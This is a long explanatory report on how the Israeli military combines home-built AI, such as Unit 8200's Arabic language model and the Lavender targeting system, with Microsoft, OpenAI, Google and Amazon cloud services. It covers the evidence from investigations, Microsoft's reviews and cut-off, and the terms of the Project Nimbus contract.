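# Israel's mix of home-built military AI and US commercial cloud models

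## What did Unit 8200 build itself, and why did it not simply buy?

The Israeli military builds some of its artificial intelligence (AI) and rents the rest from the US companies Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Much of what it builds comes from Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses phone calls, messages and other communications. Very little of the information about either the built or the rented AI is official. Outsiders rely on leaked documents, anonymous soldiers and officials, and brief statements by the companies and the military, so it matters who made each claim.

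A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce, summarise, translate and answer questions about text. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction in the billions of numbers that make up the model. The best-known example powers ChatGPT, the chatbot that the US company OpenAI released in November 2022. These models perform poorly on kinds of language that were rare in their training text. Because they always produce some likely next word, they can also give fluent answers that have no basis in fact.

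Most users of a commercial model never have a copy of it. They use it through a cloud service, in which a company rents out storage, computing power and software from its own data centres. Users send their questions and any attached documents to the company's machines, which send back the answers. This is quick to set up, but the company writes the terms of use and can close the account. Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material on a closed network, which has no connection to the internet or to a supplier's systems. To run a model there, an agency must have a copy on its own computers. It can get one from a supplier, or train or adapt a home-built model. No supplier can then switch the model off or see what people ask it.

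### The habit of building

Years before ChatGPT, when Israeli engineers began trying out off-the-shelf tools for translating and mining Arabic and Farsi, Unit 8200's leaders debated whether to hire outside specialists such as Palantir, a US data-mining company, or to write their own software. They chose to write their own. The Washington Post reported this in December 2024, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald and based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous. One of them said that by October 2023, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier. Three said that the unit had cut Arabic specialists in the same reorganisation.

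This policy produced two targeting systems, the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender, which scores people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers quoted in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. By their account, the system compared most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with known militants, gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred of the people it had marked and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers rely on the list.

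The 10 percent error rate quoted for Lavender is the share of that sample that it marked wrongly. The rate applies to the people Lavender marked, not to everyone it scored, and across a list of 37,000 it would come to about 3,700 people. The true rate may well have been higher at times. One officer said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when targets ran short, and that under looser definitions of a Hamas operative the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The military denied that such a kill list exists, called the systems auxiliary tools, and said that an analyst must independently examine every target.

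### From ChatGPT to a home-built Arabic model

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer, presented himself as the leader of the Arabic language model project in a lecture at the DefenseML conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. Few people noticed the lecture until March 2025, when it featured in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The Jerusalem Post described him more cautiously, as a former officer who said he had been part of the work.

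Sayedoff said that when ChatGPT came out, the military set up a team to find uses for the technology in intelligence. He recalled, with some irony, that people at first expected AI agents to replace all the intelligence officers, read through all of Israel's collected intelligence every five minutes, and predict the next terrorist. The team made little progress.

One obstacle to buying was that OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit build it into its closed network. +972 Magazine reported this without attributing it to Sayedoff or anyone else, and OpenAI declined to comment. No one has publicly given a reason for the refusal. OpenAI may have objected to the customer or the use, or it may have been unwilling to hand over a copy of its main product. The military later got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

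Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, told the reporters that a security agency cannot work with a service like ChatGPT and has to find a way to run AI on an internal system cut off from other networks. Goshen has an interest in the matter because his company makes language models.

The other obstacle was language. According to Sayedoff, the existing models could process only standard Arabic, which people use in news, literature and formal letters, and not the dialects they speak. For example, "What do you want?" is *madha turid* in standard Arabic and *shu biddak* in Palestinian dialect. A model that learns from written Arabic on the web is trained on many examples of the first kind and hardly any of the second. Sayedoff said that the unit therefore needed a program based "on the dialects that hate us". The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation lists Lebanese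 dialects as well as Palestinian ones.

Unit 8200 had run into this problem before. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post, in the investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that an internal audit had found some of the unit's Arabic-language systems missing key slang words and phrases. Another person described a problem with *batikh*, the word for watermelon, which Hamas operatives often used as code for a bomb. The software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit, so analysts were swamped with irrelevant mentions of watermelons. A large language model could help because it takes the surrounding sentences into account, but only if it has been trained on enough ordinary talk about watermelons to detect unusual uses of the word.

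The dialect argument for building is now somewhat weaker. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports on a new version of Jais, an Emirati AI platform that can transcribe the dialects of 19 Arab countries as well as standard Arabic. A buyer in late 2026 therefore has options that Unit 8200 did not have in 2022. The closed network is still an obstacle, because even a good product can be used there only if the supplier is willing to hand it over.

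The war got the project moving. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military called up large numbers of reservists, including language-model specialists who worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft. One unnamed security source said they brought knowledge that only a very exclusive group of companies had. Google answered that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that this work has no connection to the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. The evidence is firmer for AI21 Labs, because Goshen himself confirmed that his employees took part during their reserve duty. The term "home-built" therefore needs qualifying, since the unit did not buy a model from the US companies but did get the skills of some of their staff, through the call-up rather than a contract.

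### A hundred billion words

Sayedoff said in his lecture that the team wanted the largest possible dataset and collected all the Arabic-language data the state had ever had. A single unnamed source told +972 Magazine and its partners that the dataset contained about 100 billion words, some of them from surveillance of Palestinians under military rule.

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a five-minute call contains about 750 words, and reaching the figure of 100 billion words would take about 130 million such calls. The investigation refers to "millions" of conversations. Either there were far more calls than that word suggests, or a large share of the text came from messages, documents and other Arabic material. The published evidence does not show which.

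Conversations with no intelligence value are still useful for training a model. One security source gave the example of somebody phoning a friend to say that they are waiting outside the school. For training, the source said, "it's gold". A model can learn from such calls how speakers of a dialect shorten words, what they leave out, which phrases they use together and how a harmless request sounds. Another source explained that the internet has almost none of this material, because nobody posts transcripts of phone calls or private WhatsApp chats. The unit had training data that no commercial developer could match because it listens to a whole population. But once ordinary talk is useful for training, an agency has a reason to keep every call, whether or not it suspects anyone on the line.

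### The smaller models already at work

Unit 8200 already had smaller language models before the large one was ready, according to unnamed intelligence sources. These models sort material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and make it searchable by keyword. The army's West Bank division benefits most from them. Two sources said the models pick out Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One described a model that scans for words indicating "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during raids on a town or village.

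Translation may matter more than prediction in this account. A commander who knows no Arabic can now read raw intercepts in Hebrew, without going through the unit's language centres, and choose people to arrest from a growing list. The sources said that arrests had become significantly more frequent as a result. One said that sometimes the only reason for an arrest is that a division commander wants 100 a month in his area.

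The large model is meant to answer questions that draw on many items at once, whereas a small model sorts or translates a single item. Goshen said such a tool could, for example, determine whether two people had ever met or whether somebody had ever committed a particular act.

### Is the large model in use?

As of March 2025, reporters from +972 Magazine and its partners could not establish whether the army had deployed the model. Three Israeli security sources had confirmed to them that it existed, and training was still under way in the second half of 2024.

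The next month, The New York Times reported some of what Unit 8200 had built, after interviewing nine US and Israeli security officials. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises the findings. Unit 8200 set up an innovation hub called the Studio, which paired the unit's own people with technology workers from Google, Microsoft and Meta. The Studio produced an Arabic large language model, and the unit built a chatbot on it. After Israel killed Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024, the chatbot analysed reactions across Arabic-speaking countries.

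This is very probably the project that Sayedoff described, since the unit, the outside helpers and the shortage of dialect data are the same. If so, some version was in use in the autumn of 2024, months before the March investigation left that question open. But gauging opinion abroad after an assassination is very different from answering questions about a named person in Hebron. The investigation's sources were worried about the second use, which remains unconfirmed.

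The officials also said the chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and words Arabic had borrowed from English. It sometimes returned wrong answers, such as pictures of pipes when an analyst wanted weapons. Intelligence officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it, but the unit had cut the number of such specialists. Even so, the Times reported that the tools had greatly sped up research and analysis.

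### What critics object to, and what the military answers

Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected to the data collection itself. He said the unit had taken highly personal data from people not suspected of any crime to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Human Rights Watch (2024) had made a related argument about Gaza, concluding that the military's digital tools there apparently rely on constant surveillance of all Palestinian residents and that the military had gathered data in ways incompatible with human rights law. The worry about misuse also has some basis in the unit's history, since former soldiers testified more than a decade ago that they had monitored civilians with no militant connections to find material for blackmail, including debts, illnesses and sexual orientation.

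Invented answers are another problem. Goshen, who does not oppose the project, conceded that such models often produce answers that make no sense. Campbell called them guessing machines, and added that a tool's users are often not its builders and tend to trust it more than the builders do. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, thought that an analyst with such a tool might detect threats that humans miss, but might equally draw false connections with very serious consequences.

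How serious this is depends on what it takes to arrest someone. Several of +972 Magazine's sources said a vague suspicion is often enough to put a Palestinian in administrative detention. Detainees are held without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence, for six months, and the term can be extended.

When a fairly accurate tool searches a large population for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong. In an invented example, which does not describe any actual Israeli system, a model searches 3 million people, roughly the number of Palestinians in the West Bank, and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 3,000, is a real threat. The model catches 95 percent of the threats and wrongly flags only 2 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 2,850 people correctly and 59,940 wrongly, so about 4.5 percent of its 62,790 flags are right. The 2 percent is not comparable with Lavender's 10 percent, which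 is the share of flags that are wrong. In this example that share is above 95 percent.

The military says that people check the output of its AI tools. It told +972 Magazine and its partners that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technology, but would not discuss specifics. It told The Washington Post that the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. The most detailed account came in September 2026, after the documentary *NAZA*, named for the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, had revived the argument over AI targeting. In *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, a Hebrew report for the news site Ynet, Ben Kimon (2026) quoted unnamed security officials who agreed that algorithms help to incriminate targets but said that at least two people take part before any strike. According to the officials, an intelligence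 officer approves the target first, followed by a commander in the operations branch.

In principle this is a good answer. If the invented example included a human checker, exactly as accurate as the model and working from separate evidence, about 2,708 correct flags and about 1,199 false ones would survive, so roughly 7 in 10 would be right. If the checker merely accepted what the screen showed, all 59,940 false flags would go through. The check therefore has to be independent, and testimony about Lavender suggests that it often was not. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent 20 seconds on each target and made sure only that it was a man. The Washington Post's sources said that the army cut the required human-derived confirmation from two pieces of intelligence to one at the start of the war, and that at times it asked only whether the target was male. These accounts concern strikes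 in Gaza early in the war. The officials quoted in 2026 were also talking about strikes, and they did not say how anyone checks a name on a West Bank arrest list.

Some critics think accuracy is the wrong thing to argue about. Ben Daniel, a journalist who contributed to the March 2025 investigation, argues in his opinionated essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that the machine's mistakes were never the main danger in Gaza. When software produces targets by the thousand and officers approve them in seconds, he says, a human signature on each one reveals very little about who is being killed or why. In 2025, Israeli intelligence sources made a similar point about the West Bank, where they thought the most pressing issue was the number of arrests the models made possible. A model with fewer errors would not reduce that number.

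## What did the military buy from Microsoft and OpenAI, and what happened when Microsoft cut part of it off?

OpenAI would not let Unit 8200 build its model into a closed network, but the Israeli military could still rent OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells transcription and translation tools. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) investigated these purchases for the Associated Press in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. They interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of them anonymously. They also saw internal company data and documents. Microsoft declined to comment, and the military would not answer detailed questions about its use of commercial AI.

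One document set out a three-year contract between Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense. The Associated Press reported that the contract began in 2021 and was worth $133 million, making the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The military's service agreements included at least 635 subscriptions, listed under the names of units, bases or code words, including "8200". About two weeks after the Hamas attack, a support request marked as coming from Unit 8200's base asked Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because an outage could affect "life-saving systems".

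Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the military's central computing unit, said in a 2024 presentation that the war had strained the military's own servers and made it rely more on outside suppliers.

### How much use grew

The investigation found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than around the week before the attack of 7 October 2023. The amount of data it stored with Microsoft only doubled between that week and July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes), so it must already have stored almost 7 petabytes there before the war. Its use of Microsoft's servers for computing rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of fighting.

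The 200-fold rise is hard to interpret because the reporters gave no absolute amounts. An increase from five minutes of transcribed audio a week to 1,000 minutes is 200-fold, and so is an increase from 500 hours to 100,000. Storage only doubled, but it started from a large base, so the doubling is probably better evidence of how much the military depended on Microsoft.

OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. Until about the start of 2024, its terms barred military use. It then began to allow "national security use cases that align with our mission", while still telling customers not to use its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. The Associated Press found heavy use of OpenAI models since the October attack, so some of that use may predate the change. It is unclear how far OpenAI's rules applied, because the military bought the models from Microsoft.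 Microsoft later listed only its own rules as ones its Israeli customer had to follow.

### From a phone call to a target

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told the reporters that the military uses Azure to compile calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, and that software transcribes and translates them. The officer can then search the text for terms and patterns, such as a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document. Azure can also find passages in which people give each other directions, which analysts compare with the military's own AI systems to pinpoint locations. Analysts can also check the output of the home-built targeting systems against the material in Azure.

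Mistakes can enter at each stage. Transcription software sometimes invents words, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech model Whisper can produce sentences nobody said, including violent rhetoric. The usage data does not show which OpenAI models the military used, so it is not known whether Whisper caused any errors in Gaza.

An Israeli military intelligence officer described a machine translation error that could have put people on target lists. The officer said that the Arabic word for "payment" is also the word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software mistranslated the word as the grip when people were talking about payments, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the mistake.

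The same officer described an error unrelated to language. The only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 high school students taking exams in one area of Gaza. Another soldier said that AI may flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even if the owner lives somewhere else.

The military says an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone call used to identify a target. In the grenade case, this check nearly failed. Listening to the original recording is an extra step, and reviewers now have less time for it. Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer, said that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing a single airstrike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week.

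### What the usage figures leave out

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the investigation the first confirmation that commercial AI models were directly used in warfare. The evidence supports her claim if "use in warfare" includes processing intelligence. But the figures measure how much the military used the companies' services, and do not show which strikes or arrests any Microsoft or OpenAI model influenced. A translated call might have contributed to an airstrike or a search for hostages, or it might have had no effect.

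The reporters tried to trace a November 2023 Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon. Hoda Hijazi was fleeing the fighting by car with her mother and three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14, when the strike killed the girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped to pinpoint all targets in the past three years, and had probably identified a residence in this case. He said the error could have happened at any point. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target. Nobody has publicly connected a commercial model to the deaths.

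### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft (2025) gave its first detailed answer on 15 May, three months after the investigation appeared. It confirmed supplying the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It had also given Israel limited emergency support in the weeks after 7 October 2023 to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. After an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm it did not name, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

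In the same statement, Microsoft said that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or see into the Israeli government cloud that other companies supply. Its reviews therefore covered neither. These gaps are large because a military can translate a call in Azure and then use the result in a home-built system on a closed network. A review that found nothing wrong in Microsoft's own records could not have ruled out that the company's tools contributed to a strike.

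In *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported that Microsoft would not say whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military. Cindy Cohn, director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, welcomed the step towards openness but said many questions remained, including how the military used Microsoft's AI on its own government servers.

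### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call alleged that Unit 8200 stored recordings of millions of calls made daily in Gaza and the West Bank in a customised, separate area of Azure. This account comes from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches inquiry into claims Israel used its tech for mass surveillance* (2025), which reproduces part of the Guardian's coverage.

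The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to a summary by the US news site Common Dreams, the project dated back to a 2021 meeting between Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The aim was to store "a million calls per hour". The archive in the Netherlands had reached 11,500 terabytes, or roughly 200 million hours of recordings.

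That would be about 38 hours of calls for every resident of Gaza and the West Bank. However, someone may have calculated the number of hours from the amount of storage, because dividing the storage by the hours gives 57.5 megabytes per hour, almost exactly the space that uncompressed telephone-quality sound takes up. If the unit compressed its recordings, as phone networks do, the same space would hold many more hours.

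An archive on this scale could have supplied the whole training set for Unit 8200's Arabic language model. The set's 100 billion words would equal about 130 million five-minute calls, which the unit could collect in less than six days at a million calls an hour. This calculation does not show that the unit used the calls this way.

The August report also described how the calls were used, which the usage figures could not show. Three sources from Unit 8200 said that the storage platform had helped in preparing deadly airstrikes, according to the Guardian text carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Human Rights Watch (2025) cited the unit's sources as saying that the authorities had used the information in the West Bank to blackmail people, detain them or justify killings afterwards. This is the most direct public evidence linking a Microsoft service to strikes, but it is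 anonymous testimony about a general practice, and it concerns stored recordings more than the output of an AI model.

### The cut-off

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August 2025 and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. This time the company said explicitly that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Six weeks later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled some of one ministry unit's subscriptions, along with specific storage and AI services, but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

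Smith did not name the unit or say how many subscriptions it had lost. He also did not withdraw the May finding about harm. Microsoft based the September decision on a different rule, its ban on mass surveillance, which it can apply without knowing whether a recording ever led to a strike.

The reviewers never looked at the ministry's stored files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in such an investigation. They worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records, which can show how much storage a customer rents and where, but not whose voices are in the recordings. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. But some of the September evidence came from Microsoft's own records, so the company might have found it in the spring if it had asked the right questions. By then the Associated Press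 had quoted an officer on the use of Azure for mass surveillance.

Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with a report, which Davies and Abraham (2026) covered for the Guardian in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The ministry had been given a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but Microsoft did not report the ministry's answer. Microsoft still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation.

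Microsoft also said it will look more closely at national security contracts before signing them, and review its policies when a project or a political situation changes. Staff will get more guidance on acceptable uses and can report concerns anonymously through a new internal channel. The company is also re-examining how it handles security clearances outside the United States. It did not say why, but an employee with a foreign government's clearance may know things about a project that they are not allowed to tell head office.

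These controls should make it harder to sign a contract like Unit 8200's without senior people noticing, but none lets Microsoft see what a customer stores. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticised the report because nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and because it did not mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli branch.

### Where the recordings went

No public evidence shows where the recordings ended up. Microsoft, citing press reports from the time, says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competing cloud platform. It does not name the platform or confirm that the data arrived.

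The move may have begun seven weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. A complaint to the Irish data protection authority in December 2025 alleges that a transfer started one day after the Guardian's report of 6 August, according to The Irish Times (2025). The complaint also alleges that Microsoft helped by greatly raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move in and out of its storage accounts at a time. It relies on screenshots from a Microsoft system, and whistleblowers have offered to answer the regulator's questions about them.

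If the allegation is right, the unit had weeks to save its archive, so it lost a supplier but perhaps not much data. It may also have had substitutes for some of the AI services, because its own smaller models already transcribed Arabic and translated it into Hebrew. Nothing published shows that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft did show that a supplier can withdraw service from a military customer during a war, which the Project Nimbus contract reportedly forbids Google and Amazon from doing.

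### Complaints and a warning

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Ekō filed the Irish complaint. Ireland has the leading role because Microsoft's European headquarters is there. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the regulator confirmed it was assessing the complaint. The complaint covers the stored calls and a permit system that the council considers central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*.

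On 7 December 2026, Ekō and the Dutch advocacy group The Rights Forum asked the Dutch data protection authority to act over the same system. *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, an article on Joop, the Dutch broadcaster BNNVARA's news and opinion site, describes Al-Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to get travel permits, including for work, family visits and medical care. Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on. The groups say the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence.

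The groups' evidence comes from a whistleblower inside Microsoft. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the material and confirmed that important functions of the app, including surveillance and login checks, run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. This finding supports the claim about where the processing happens better than the claim about intelligence sharing. The groups also cite a technical review that found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they describe this as a high-risk capability, not proven use, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), a Bosnian broadcaster's version of a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

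Microsoft told Anadolu that it took the allegations and its duties under European data protection law seriously, and that it would investigate and answer any questions from regulators. It also said that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads, but that all customers must follow its terms of use.

Also on 7 December, the evening before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a second warning letter. They argue there is a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that its Israeli contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and other atrocities, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. The groups want an independent investigation of all Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government, an end to any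 service that may contribute to violations, and the full findings on Unit 8200. Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the review's factual findings. The report it released in June 2026 is several pages long but describes those findings only briefly and in general terms.

The letter relies largely on earlier journalism, and neither contains enough evidence to link a particular strike to a particular service. The data protection complaints do not require that link, because they depend on whether Microsoft processed personal data unlawfully in Europe. EU law allows regulators to demand access to data that Microsoft has chosen not to look at.

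## What do Google and Amazon supply under Project Nimbus, and can they limit its use?

Google and Amazon serve the Israeli state from data centres inside Israel, under a contract called Project Nimbus. Microsoft's Israeli customer, by contrast, kept data in the Netherlands, which gives European regulators some power over Microsoft. The Israeli officials who drafted the Nimbus contract wanted to prevent any foreign court, campaign group or company executive from interrupting the service.

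### What Israel bought

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract in 2021. It is worth about $1.2 billion over an initial seven years, until about 2028, and could be extended. That is roughly $170 million a year, compared with about $44 million a year for Microsoft's contract with the defence ministry. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Nimbus serves the whole Israeli state and two companies share the money.

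Israel's Finance Ministry ran the purchase of Nimbus, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described as a request for proposals from that ministry, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. But the ministry's announcement of the contract included the "defense establishment" among the intended users, and both the defence ministry and the military became customers.

The services under Nimbus range from video calls to machine-learning software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in 2026 that Google supplies large-scale storage, image and video analysis, and tools for developing AI models. A customer can use such tools to train its own model on rented machines, so the distinction between home-built and commercial AI is not always clear. Nimbus also includes online marketplaces of other companies' software. Google's marketplace offers Foundry, a data analysis tool from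 Palantir, a company Unit 8200 once considered hiring.

The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (May 2024) describes a 63-page Israeli procurement document that lists who must buy cloud services through Nimbus. They include the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers: Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes Heron drones, and Rafael, which makes Spike missiles. The arms makers do not have to use cloud services, but if they do, they must buy them from Google or Amazon unless two government committees exempt them.

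The document does not show what the arms makers buy or which of the two companies they buy it from. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon, which could be anything from email to engineering. This is good evidence that Nimbus extends to the arms industry, but not that anyone has designed a missile on Google's or Amazon's servers.

### A contract written to prevent a cut-off

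In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported the terms of the Nimbus contract. They drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations.

According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict or suspend Israel's access, even if their policies change or Israel breaks their terms of use. A company that did so would face heavy financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. A Finance Ministry analysis concluded that Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

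The reporters saw contract terms that entitle Israel to put "any content data they wish" in the cloud. The broader phrase about using any service is weaker evidence because it comes from the ministry's own analysis, and one party to a contract may read it in its own favour. Google would not tell the reporters which of Israel's demands it had accepted. However, according to an Israeli government memo written several months after the signing, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract. The Intercept had also reported that a Google lawyer warned in an email that, to win the deal, the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract on terms that favoured the government.

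If the ministry's reading is correct, the contract also covers products released after 2021. Cloud companies keep adding AI models, and Israeli agencies could presumably use each new one without negotiating what they may use it for.

The officials worried that they could lose the service in two ways. Activists might use European laws to sue the companies over human rights violations, or Google or Amazon might give in to employees or shareholders and, in the words of one document, "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage". Microsoft's cut-off in September 2025 was very close to what they had feared.

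Microsoft competed for Nimbus and lost, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon were willing to accept these conditions. Microsoft does business with the Israeli military under separate contracts. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move its archive of intercepted calls to Amazon's cloud.

Google and Amazon are still technically able to switch off an account, but they would have to break the contract and pay for doing so, whereas Microsoft could rely on its standard terms. It is not publicly known whether Google or Amazon could refuse to extend Nimbus when the first seven years end.

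### Payments as a code

Israel also wanted to be told if a foreign court ever obtained its data. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American law enforcement agencies can compel US cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad, including on servers in Israel. The court or agency often forbids the company to tell the customer. Israeli officials worried that investigators looking into abuses of Palestinians might obtain government data this way.

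According to the leaked documents, the company must then send Israel a payment within 24 hours of handing over the data, and the amount reveals the country. The amount, in shekels, is the country's international dialling code followed by enough zeros to make four digits. If an Italian court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, Google would pay 3,900 shekels (a little under $1,200), because Italy's dialling code is 39. If the company decided that the gag order ruled out even this hint, it would pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), and Israel would learn that someone had obtained data but not which country.

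The signal would come too late to stop the transfer and would not identify the files. It could still give Israel time to protest diplomatically, prepare a legal defence or move similar data elsewhere.

Legal experts, including several former US prosecutors, told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might violate a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Others thought it was a clever workaround that might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. The Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, and that a company might then have to break either the contract or the law.

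Amazon said it has no processes to circumvent its confidentiality obligations. Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal duties in the United States or any other country, and Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law baseless. Neither the companies nor the ministry denied in these statements that the contract contains the payment clause. A company could sign such a clause and intend to ignore it if a court order came. Its denial would then be true, but the clause would be of little use to Israel. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent a coded payment.

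### Google's assurances and the evidence against them

Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Its spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk told The Intercept this in May 2024 when asked about the arms makers, and added that the government ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with Google's terms of service.

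The first part of the answer is misleading as a description of how Israel uses Nimbus. It is hard to disprove, though, because it describes what the contract is aimed at, and a service aimed at office work can also store intelligence files. Training materials that The Intercept obtained in 2022 confirmed that the defence ministry would use Google's cloud. Multiple Israeli security sources told +972 Magazine and its partners that the army had made extensive use of the infrastructure set up through Nimbus, including the data centres the two companies built in Israel.

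Israeli officials have been more open about the military benefits than Google has. In July 2024, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky of the military's computing unit told a conference near Tel Aviv that the army was using cloud storage. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* described this as the first public confirmation. Dembinsky credited the big technology companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, but did not say how much came from Nimbus rather than Microsoft. In early 2024, Gaby Portnoy, then head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said publicly that Nimbus specifically was contributing to victory on the battlefield, but he declined to elaborate.

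The second part of Google's answer, about its terms of service, conflicts with the leaked documents. If Google agreed to put the contract above its own rules, it has no right to act when a ministry breaks those rules, so the ministry's promise to comply with them means little. The Intercept also reported that "adjusted" policies, agreed between Google and Israel, govern Nimbus in place of Google's general cloud terms. Google maintains that it has been clear about the terms and that nothing has changed.

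Before Google signed, its lawyers and policy staff warned that its cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses, according to press reports that EFF summarises, and employees feared that Israel could use the tools for surveillance or other military purposes. These warnings show that Google knew of the risk, but not that the harm happened. EFF acknowledges that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not yet emerged for all the companies, but argues that they should investigate anyway because the risk is credible and people will already have been harmed by the time evidence leaks.

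In May 2024, Google's public AI principles still included explicit commitments to avoid whole categories of harmful use, and Kowalczyk told The Intercept that the company would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance. Google dropped the explicit commitments when it revised the principles in 2025. It now promises human oversight, due diligence and safeguards in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

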